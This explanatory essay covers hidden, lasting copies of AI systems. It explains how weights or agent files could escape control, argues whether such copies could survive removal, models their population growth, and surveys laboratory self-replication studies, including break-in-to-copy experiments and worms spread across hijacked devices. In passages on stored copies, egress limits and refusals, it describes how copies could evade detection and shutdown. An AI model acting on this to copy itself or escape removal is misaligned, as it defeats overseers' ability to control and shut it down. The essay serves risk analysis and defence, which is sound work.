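# Detecting and preventing hidden, lasting copies of AI systems

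## What a hidden AI copy is and what it needs to last

A hidden AI copy is a duplicate of an AI system, running or stored, in a place where the people responsible for the system do not know to look. Such copies are a concern because a developer or government that decides to switch a model off, perhaps because it has begun to behave dangerously, can switch off only the copies it knows about. A hidden copy could keep running on another machine, or sit on a disk until someone or something starts it. How realistic this is depends a good deal on ordinary facts about files, computers and electricity.

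### Weights, inference and the harness

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and agents, is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Running a model is called inference. A computer takes in some text, uses the weights to calculate the next token (a word or part of a word), and then repeats the process for the token after that.

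A model alone only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, ordinary software that gives the model instructions, carries out any commands in its output, such as opening a file or running a program, and passes the results back. Most harnesses also keep notes for the model between sessions, since the weights do not normally change with use.

The harness also makes self-copying conceivable. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the file system that stores them could copy the file and start an identical instance. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) count a transfer as self-replication only if the weights, the harness and the starting instructions all arrive and the new copy answers requests. This is a sensible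 definition, because a model cannot act from a machine that cannot run it.

### How big the files are and what it takes to run them

A weight file's size is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a USB stick. One with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, or one terabyte (TB), which fits on a single ordinary disk.

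Running the model is more demanding, because the weights have to be in the fast memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), on a single GPU, an A100 with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 54 GB, which leaves about 26 GB for everything else. Compressing the weights reduces the memory needed but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. *Qwen3.6-27B for NInfer*, published by a developer under the name neroued, provides a version of the same model at a little over five bits per parameter, in a 17.5 GB file that is small enough to fit in the memory of a high-end gaming card.

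Running a trillion-parameter model can take two full GPU servers. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model of that size, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. For this version, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a deployment guide from a widely used inference project, gives 16 H800 GPUs as the smallest practical unit for long inputs and lists 16 of the newer H200s as a tested alternative. Eight H200s would be a tight fit. Each has 141 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA, so an eight-GPU server has 1,128 GB, and the weights leave only 128 GB across all eight GPUs for the working memory that each conversation takes up. The specifications in NVIDIA's *DGX H200* put the maximum draw of such a server at about 10.2 kilowatts. Two of them could therefore draw about 20 kilowatts continuously, excluding cooling.

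Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, but this doesn't greatly reduce the memory it needs. Different tokens use different parameters, so the whole set has to stay loaded, as AMD (2026) explains in a guide to the larger Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters in a 1.56 TB file. AMD ran it on eight GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The weights took up 191 GiB on each GPU, and a single conversation at the maximum length of a million tokens would add another 14 GiB.

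Someone also has to pay for the hardware a hidden copy runs on. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports running the model on 32 rented H100 GPUs for $64 an hour. This is the company's own rate for spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can usually take it back at short notice. At that rate, one copy costs about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 for a 30-day month.

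### Stored copies and running copies

Stored and running copies are worth treating separately because a stored copy needs only a disk, while a running one can need a rack of GPUs. A stored copy consists of weights or agent files that nothing is running. It uses no processor time and sends no traffic, and it lasts as long as the disk stays readable and nobody wipes it. But it cannot earn money, move when someone searches for it, or repair itself as the disk decays. A person, a scheduled program or another copy that is already running has to start it, and it then needs a machine big enough to run it.

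A running copy performs inference, so it needs processors, power and usually a network connection. Unless it has taken over someone else's machine, it also needs an account and money. Even on a hijacked machine, it often depends on credentials such as passwords or digital keys. All of this leaves records, though they may go unread. Cloud companies bill for GPU hours, data centres meter electricity, network equipment logs connections, and online services usually record the time and origin of each login.

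*RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly divides the ability into obtaining the weights, getting them running on new computers, obtaining the money or computing power to keep going, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers while avoiding a return to human control. A stored copy has already met the first requirement and can put off the other three indefinitely. A running copy has to meet all four and keep meeting the last two every day. The institute treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not treat success on each task separately as proof that the model can.

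Seeing no unusual network activity gives a defender decent evidence against a large running copy, but almost none against a copy stored as a file on a disk.

### Three kinds of copy

The simplest case to picture is a copy of the weights on outside machines. If the developer keeps its weights private, the file first has to leave the developer's network, a step called weight exfiltration. The file's size helps the defender, because a terabyte is slow to move through a connection with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. Once the copy is running on its own hardware, it doesn't depend on any AI company, so none can cut it off.

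Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model. Mistral, the French AI company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and anyone with the disk space may keep them. Finding that file on a server is no more alarming than finding a copy of Linux. It would be alarming to find an agent running on the model that nobody set up, or that nobody remembers setting up, but such an agent is much harder to recognise from the file alone.

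In the second case, the weights never leave the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper on AI systems that do AI research, describes an "unauthorized internal deployment", in which agents inside a company use its own servers for purposes that nobody approved. The paper gives the example of agent-written malware that gets into the development infrastructure, and notes that a rogue employee could cause similar harm. An egress limit doesn't help here, because the weights are already next to some of the best hardware in the world, and the company pays for the electricity to run it.

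A hidden AI copy is now commonly called a "rogue deployment". *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The definition also covers agents on outside machines, but the report concerns agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. A serious weakness of an internal copy is that a single organisation owns every machine it could run on and can, in principle, check what each is doing.

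The third kind of copy includes an agent's files but not the model's weights. Many agents consist of a publicly available harness plus a few text files that hold the agent's instructions, personality and memory. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, those files total roughly 50 kilobytes, about a twenty-millionth of a one-terabyte weight file. The model runs on the servers of a company that sells access to it. Someone can therefore copy the agent by moving the text files to another computer and starting the harness there. A very cheap server is enough, and the transfer would be too small to trigger any egress limit.

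An agent stored as text files is lightweight, but it depends on a model provider. It needs an account and someone to pay for it. Each step of its reasoning passes through the provider's systems, and the provider can refuse to serve it. The agent may be able to switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model that somebody else hosts, keeping its instructions and memories but changing the underlying model. Whether it still counts as the same AI depends on what people were trying to shut down. Switching models does not preserve a danger that lay in the original weights, but it may well preserve one that lay in the agent's goals and instructions.

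| Kind of copy | Where inference happens | What it cannot run without | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on outside machines | On those machines | GPUs, power, and money or someone else's hardware | The owner of the machines, or the cloud company |
| Unauthorised deployment inside the developer | On the developer's own GPUs | GPU time that nobody accounts for | The developer |
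| Agent made of text files | On a model provider's servers | A small server, an account and a way to pay | The model provider and the server's host |

### What defenders have to do

Defenders have four jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Preventing a copy means stopping it from being made, for instance by keeping agents away from the weights. Detecting a copy means finding out that it exists. Containing it means stopping it from spreading or doing harm, perhaps by cutting its network connection, though it may still be there. Eradicating it means removing every copy, so that none can restart the rest.

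The difference between stored and running copies causes the most trouble during eradication. Air and colleagues note that a spreading agent cannot be contained at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. Switching off the running copies is not enough if a stored copy remains and something is left to start it. For an open-weight model, eradication has to mean removing the unauthorised deployments, along with the agent files and the access that let them run, because deleting every copy of the weights is not a realistic goal.

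The standard measure of detection, dwell time, comes from ordinary computer security. It is the time between an intrusion and its discovery, so intrusions that nobody ever discovers are missing from every average. Stored copies make this problem worse because they give a defender so little to discover.

### The origin of "autonomous replication and adaptation"

Researchers began testing whether AI models could copy themselves in early 2023, and the terms used to describe this ability date from then. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could "autonomously replicate and acquire resources". ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at the task, but that a reliable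 judgement would require further experiments on the final model.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to that July, when the testing team, then called ARC Evals and now METR, proposed it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses the term for a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, creating copies, and adapting to new challenges "in the wild". The team built 12 tasks around these abilities and tested four agents, which completed only the easiest tasks. In *ARC Evals new report*, the post announcing the work, the team said it wanted early warning signs because it might be hard even to set an upper limit on the damage from a robust form of ARA.

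*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a rougher document from the same circle, proposes a threshold for where the danger would begin. Its author offered it as a personal sketch, not an official definition. It describes a hypothetical agent in an unmonitored data centre with a machine to work on, internet access, its own weights and harness, and some money. The agent crosses the threshold if it can fund and create replicas of itself from there and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". Funding means earning more than it spends on its own upkeep. This is a much higher bar than copying a file, even though the test assumes the agent already has its weights.

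AI companies adopted the term. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on a later model, OpenAI reported a score of 0% on ARA tasks over 100 trials, though the model completed some of the steps. Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, it downgraded this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. The early scores are now outdated, since by May 2026 Air and colleagues had agents completing the whole sequence in the laboratory, from break-in to working copy, against deliberately easy targets.

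## Arguments about whether copies could survive shutdown and competition

An agent that copies itself once in a laboratory has not shown that its copies could last. To last, they would need hardware month after month, would have to pay for it or steal it, and would have to multiply at least as fast as people remove them. Laboratory tests can check some of these requirements, but both those who think copies could survive and those who doubt it still rely largely on argument.

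METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) presents the case for concern and divides the scenario into stages. First, a capable model gets beyond its developer's control through a public release, theft or escape. Some agents built on it then run with no human in charge. They obtain money, use it to buy computing power and run more copies, until the population is too large and scattered for the authorities to shut down. METR looked for a stage at which this would reliably fail and found no decisive barrier to large populations.

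That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because several partial barriers can together make success unlikely. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, given success at the ones before it, all four would succeed about 13% of the time. But there may be many attempts, and ten independent attempts at 13% each would give about a 75% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop the others, so the true figure would probably be lower.

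METR later gave the scenario lower priority and put more of its effort into other risks, such as AI that speeds up AI research. The usual argument for this order is that an agent with bad aims could probably do more damage from inside a company than as a hidden copy. Companies knowingly give millions of agents access to sensitive work, whereas a hidden copy has to work at the edges of society while people hunt for it. Autonomous replication also began partly as a yardstick. It is useful for this even if other disasters are more likely, because it is easier to measure than most dangers, and a model that can't manage it probably can't do much worse without help.

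### Why copies might stay marginal

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle to a copy's survival. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The owners of these centres meter the computing power they sell, and registries of who owns AI chips would make unexplained use stand out more.

But this helps more against training a model than against running one. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Governments trying to contain a dangerous model would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. A hidden copy needs only a few suitable machines that nobody is checking, and these can exist even if 99% of the world's chips are well monitored.

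A copy that rents hardware would also have to earn enough to pay for it. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single GPU that ran their smaller models at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A 122-billion-parameter model needed two newer GPUs, at $5–8 an hour for the pair. An agent that can do paid work might well earn this much, but ordinary companies run the same models and sell the same work, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of the hardware. A hidden copy would have to sell in that market without a legal identity or any recourse against clients who don't pay. Honest work might cover the rent for one copy but leave little to fund a second.

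A copy could avoid paying for computing power by running on hijacked computers, but it would have to compete for them with their owners and with criminals. Owners would want their machines back, and those who use their GPUs would find it hard to overlook someone else's model running on them. Malware that mines cryptocurrency commonly removes competing miners from the machines it infects, and it would have the same reason to remove an AI model. Most computers that a worm can reach also lack a GPU that could run a large model at a useful speed.

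Finally, a copied model goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Within a year or two, a copy of today's best model would be competing for work with much cheaper models and trying to evade defenders who use much better ones.

An outdated copy may still persist, just as old malware survives on neglected machines even though modern security software could easily remove it. A group of agents could also switch to a newer open-weight model, although this would mean abandoning the original weights. Hidden copies would also keep falling behind only if developers kept improving their models. If governments halted AI development because it had become dangerous, hidden copies of the strongest existing models would no longer become outdated, and this is one of the situations in which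 people would most want those copies gone.

All these arguments also assume that someone is removing the copies. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with those of other organisations, no single party can enforce a shutdown once a population of agents is loose in an open environment. The organisation that first deployed the agents can cap their number, resources and total spending beforehand, but it has much less power afterwards.

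The economic argument that copies could not cover their costs is strong for a large running population of the models that need the most computing power. It is much weaker for a handful of small copies, and it hardly applies to stored copies, which have no costs.

### Agents made of text files

An agent that consists of a few text files and a public harness avoids most of these obstacles. It needs no GPU of its own, and it doesn't go out of date, because the same files will work with next year's model, probably better than before.

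Such agents also vary in a way that copied weights do not, because their instructions and memories change as they work. Two copies soon differ, and each passes on its own version when it copies itself. Versions that lead to more copying become more common, as with chain letters, whether or not the agents have a real desire to spread.

The argument against survival is that the agent depends on outside companies. A host can close its server, and a payment company can close its account. The model provider has the most power because, if it learned to recognise a spreading agent, it could cut off all the copies it serves at once, which nobody could do to copies running on stolen weights.

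The provider has to pick out these copies from a very large number of legitimate agents that use the same harness and make similar requests. Some copies may also have a human owner who wants them to run or has forgotten about them, and an agent cut off by one provider may find another. The copies' survival depends largely on whether models small enough for cheap or stolen hardware can run an agent competently for weeks. If they can't, a few companies can shut the copies down. Air and colleagues got working copies out of models that run on one or two GPUs, so this protection has already weakened. However, short tests against easy targets are weak evidence that a copy could operate independently for weeks.

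These agents would also probably do less harm than an escaped frontier model. They would run scams, send spam and steal computing time, making them a nuisance on the scale of computer viruses, at least while providers keep control of the models behind them.

### Natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the broader version of the selection argument. Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, even if the agent doesn't intend this.

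For the first premise, he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. For the second premise, he imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so on average it does better, and other companies imitate it. AI generations could also be extremely short, so a great deal of selection could happen within a human lifetime.

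Hendrycks focuses mostly on competition between companies and between armies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from advanced AI, applies the same logic to self-copying systems: copies better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference replace the rest.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks gives a series of verbal arguments rather than a model of the kind used in evolutionary biology. The objection is fair, because Lewontin's conditions establish that selection happens, but not how strong it is or which traits it favors.

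The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a more detailed criticism in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but say that dog breeding does too. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they have often chosen docile ones. Companies, customers and regulators similarly choose which AI systems to keep, and they mostly want obedient ones. Competition need not undermine this selection for obedience. Airlines compete hard, and flying has still become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

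This argument is a decent answer to Hendrycks on commercial AI, but it gives little reassurance about hidden copies. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Nobody selects hidden copies for good behaviour, and people searching for them remove the ones that are easiest to find, leaving those that are harder to detect.

Another of Boudry and Friederich's points applies better to AI copies. Selection needs inherited differences, and they class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because the viruses copy themselves without changing. Faithful copies of a weight file are also identical, so selection can't favor one over another unless something retrains them. The evolutionary argument is therefore much stronger for agents made of text files than for stolen weights. A capable agent could also rewrite itself on purpose.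 Boudry and Friederich would call this design rather than blind selection, but the distinction would matter little to a defender trying to remove the rewritten agent.

An agent can have a reason to copy itself even without an evolutionary history. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's 2026 company assessment, suggests that the motive could come from training, because training rewards agents for tackling a problem by any means available and extra computing power is often useful.

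Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher argued in 2026 that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI copies breed resistance, much as antibiotics do in bacteria, because the copies they miss are the ones that survive. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, largely accepts this. He expects self-copying AI to get loose eventually, by accident or malice, and thinks it would probably be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race with no permanent winner, as with computer viruses. He adds that self-spreading software has been loose since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and has not come close to bringing down civilisation.

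In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) remain concerned. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious harm. They also cite laboratory demonstrations of self-copying, including work by Air and colleagues, but grant that these abilities did not come from evolution.

Boudry's comparison is good evidence that self-spreading software doesn't automatically spread everywhere. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because an agent may find new methods, while a classic worm uses the ones its author gave it. The comparison also gives no reason to think defenders could remove every copy, since decades of effort have not eliminated computer viruses.

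Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for an assessment that regulators could use to measure whether a system of agents can evolve, alongside the usual checks on what its model can do.

### A population calculation

Simple arithmetic gives one threshold of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that running copies double every 3 days when nobody removes any. The growth rate is then the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3, or about 0.23 a day, so 100 copies become about 126 after one day.

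Now let defenders remove copies so that each lasts L days on average. They remove a fraction 1/L of the population each day, and the number of copies, N, changes at the rate

dN/dt = (0.23 − 1/L) × N

The population shrinks when L, the average time before defenders remove a copy, is below about 4.3 days (1/L > 0.23). Each copy then makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before defenders remove it. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

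| Average life of a copy | Net growth per day | 1,000 copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | +0.23 | about 1 million |
| 10 days | +0.13 | about 51,000 |
| 4.3 days | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | −0.02 | about 570 |
| 3 days | −0.10 | about 46 |

If shutdowns shorten copies' average life to just below the threshold, the population will shrink slowly. With an average life of 4 days, a population of 1,000 would take about a year to fall to a single copy. With an average life of 3 days, it would take a little under ten weeks.

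The average also includes the copies that defenders are slow to find. If defenders remove 80% of copies after one day but take 60 days to remove the rest, the average life is 12.8 days and the population still grows quickly. To bring the average below 4.3 days, they could let no more than about one copy in eighteen last the full 60 days.

Selection makes copies harder to remove over time. For example, 990 of 1,000 copies might last 3 days on average, while the other 10 have an inherited difference that makes them last 6. After a month, the total would have fallen to about 115, and the defenders might reasonably think they were winning. But the number of longer-lived copies would have been growing all along, and after 90 days there would be about 3,300 copies, nearly all of them hard to remove.

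The model leaves out several factors that would help defenders. Growth slows as the machines that are easy to obtain run out. At $1–2 an hour each, a million rented copies would cost at least $24 million a day, so the top row of the table is not a forecast. Removals also tend to come in batches, because many copies may depend on the same account, model provider or security flaw. On the other hand, rapid growth could overwhelm responders, and copies would then last longer as their numbers grew.

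The most serious omission is stored copies. N excludes them because they are not running, and shortening the lives of running copies does not affect them. Suppose defenders hold the average life of a running copy to 3 days, but something starts a stored copy every 10 days. The running population then never settles at zero, and averages about one copy for as long as the restarts continue. If the defenders move on to other work and the average life rises back to 10 days, a single restarted copy would become, on average, about 50 within a month.

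## Laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves

How fast a population of copies could grow depends partly on how often an attempt to copy succeeds. Since late 2024, several teams have measured this by telling an agent to copy itself and counting how often it succeeds. These tests don't show whether a model would try without instructions. To copy itself, an agent has to get into another machine, put the files there, get the model running and, if the copies are to spread, start the next round of copying. Each team made at least one of these steps easier than it would normally be, so a success rate means little without knowing which steps were made easier.

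### Early tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves without human help. Freiberger gives success rates of 50% for the Llama agent and 90% for the Qwen agent in *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The team's paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), contrasts this result with those of OpenAI and Google, which had rated their own flagship models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

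Much of the contrast probably comes from the task. The Fudan agents already had access to their own weights and to the place where the copy would go. They had to write some code, copy the files and start a second instance, which took roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models were already good at. They didn't have to break into anything or earn money. The team had little hardware and ran few trials, so the gap between 50% and 90% is weak evidence that one model was better than the other.

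In the group's March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 11 of the 32 AI systems tested copied themselves. Some of those 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters. These results made it hard to argue that an agent with access to its weights and a suitable machine could not copy itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a wider range of abilities with RepliBench, which it published in 2025. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, although a summary by the institute counts 201 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. These scores are "pass@10", which means that a model gets ten attempts and only one has to succeed. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure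 for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the chance of success when the first failure would alert somebody.

The models did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating cloud companies' websites. They struggled to get copies running on new machines, to keep lasting access to those machines, and to pass the identity checks that some companies require of new customers. One of the harder tasks required an agent to place copies of itself across a network, and then required a copy to do the same. The models' difficulty in keeping access was mildly reassuring for anyone worried about hidden copies, since a copy needs that access to last.

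The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, cited by Air and colleagues, shows that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved a good deal in the year since, so current scores are probably higher.

### From break-in to working copy

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, tested break-in and replication as a single task. The Fudan tests had not required a break-in, and RepliBench had scored each ability separately. Air's team gave an agent the address of a machine running a web application with one planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, install a model and harness there, and get the new copy to answer requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments.

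The open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models couldn't, because their weights stay on the companies' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it installed another developer's model, not the rate at which it copied itself.

| Model | What it installed | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, out of all runs |
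|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
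| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The samples are small. With 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be between about 22% and 47%. But the rise from one generation to the next is too large to be luck, at least for Anthropic's models.

The older models struggled mainly with the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, mostly because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but seldom got the installed model to answer. These are failures of ordinary system administration. Customers pay for that work, so AI companies want their models to be good at it, and developers can hardly avoid teaching a model to install software even if they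 train it to refuse to hack.

Refusals stopped many runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. But refusals are a poor barrier against someone who wants to build a worm, because they depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals was 19% at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, with a different kind of flaw at each stage. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the chain after three copies, while the last copy was working and able to continue. The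 demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

An agent that fails can try again, so a 6% success rate could be enough to sustain a spreading population. If each attempt took an hour, a copy would succeed about once every 17 hours. Counting refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 of 421 attempts at the third stage, which would be about once every 70 hours. Even at that rate, a population would grow if defenders took more than about three days, on average, to remove each copy.

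The calculation's least realistic assumption is an endless supply of easy targets. The agents knew which machine to attack, and that machine had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such GPUs, which they did not test.

They also acknowledge that their targets lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection of a real company network, and that the login details were in places where real web applications rarely keep them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He seems right about the success rates, but his point is a weaker answer to the concern about survival,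 because a copy doesn't need to get into a well-run network if it can find a neglected one.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Qwen3.5-122B and its files total about 119 GB. Moving them in an hour requires an average of about 260 megabits a second, which ought to stand out in an ordinary office. But the paper argues that large model transfers and new inference servers are routine in AI infrastructure, which is also where most of the suitable GPUs are. A few agents also downloaded the public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine, without any suggestion from the researchers. A defender who watches only for large transfers between internal machines would miss these downloads.

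Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. Reading traffic logs a week later is useful for finding copies, but it won't prevent the first few.

### A worm that runs on stolen GPUs

Every target in the Palisade tests had the hardware to run a model. A June 2026 study covered a more ordinary mix of machines. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, attributes the study to researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow.

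Researchers built a worm that runs open-weight models on the GPUs of machines it has infected and uses the models' output to plan further attacks. The test network contained Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and the worm spread through weaknesses common in company networks. It worked out a separate approach for each target, so fixing any single flaw would not have stopped it.

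The researchers conclude that self-sustaining AI-driven threats "are no longer theoretical". They stress that the attacker pays nothing for each new infection, because the victims supply the computing power. This weakens the argument that a hidden copy could not pay for the computing power it needs. But the worm still needs GPUs. If only a few of the infected machines have one, defenders who find those few can cut off the planning that the other machines depend on.

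People designed the worm to spread, so it is better evidence about what criminals may soon build than about what an agent might do by accident, though a worm of this sort could persist after its creators lose interest in it.

### Cheap household devices

Both studies from the first half of 2026 relied on GPUs, which are scarce and usually have an owner who cares about them. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether an AI could spread without GPUs. They tested several parts of the problem separately, with different models.

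Researchers first tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 a box (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split it across all 15. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-word email takes about a quarter of an hour, and an agent's task that needs 100,000 tokens of output takes about three days. The researchers set this up themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware and not any model's ability to spread.

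Many such devices are poorly protected. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had infected more than two million at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The researchers calculated that a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with each copy spread across 15 devices. Together they would produce about 80,000 tokens a second, the same output as 40 H100 GPUs.

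Two million hijacked TV boxes would supply surprisingly little computing power. At the spot price of $2 an hour that Hyperstack reported for an H100, anyone could rent the same output for about $80 an hour. Even this estimate of the boxes' output may be too high, because 133,000 groups of boxes at the measured speed would produce only about 52,000 tokens a second. Hijacking them would make no sense for computing power alone, but a hidden copy would gain machines that no cloud company could switch off.

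A copy that moves between household devices has to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, where drivers and software libraries often clash. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, managed this on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which included a small single-board computer, a Mac and a machine with a gaming GPU. It installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. Unlike conventional malware, which fails on a device its author did not prepare for, an agent can read the error message and try something else.

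Zhou and Freeman also let each agent leave notes for the next. The first generation of agents succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations, which had notes on what earlier ones had tried, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model couldn't come up with the right questions.

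The result weakens the reassuring argument that natural selection cannot act on copies with identical weight files, because some copies' notes will be more useful than others'. The experiment ran for only six generations and showed learning rather than selection, but it did show that a copy can pass on something useful without retraining.

The final test combined the steps. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other machines, get Llama 3.1 8B running on each and start the next generation. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

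GLM-5.2 directed the worm from elsewhere and did not copy itself. The model that spread, Llama, was much smaller and could not have directed the worm. If someone had cut the connection to GLM-5.2 halfway through, the infected machines would have kept their copies of Llama, but the worm would probably have stopped spreading.

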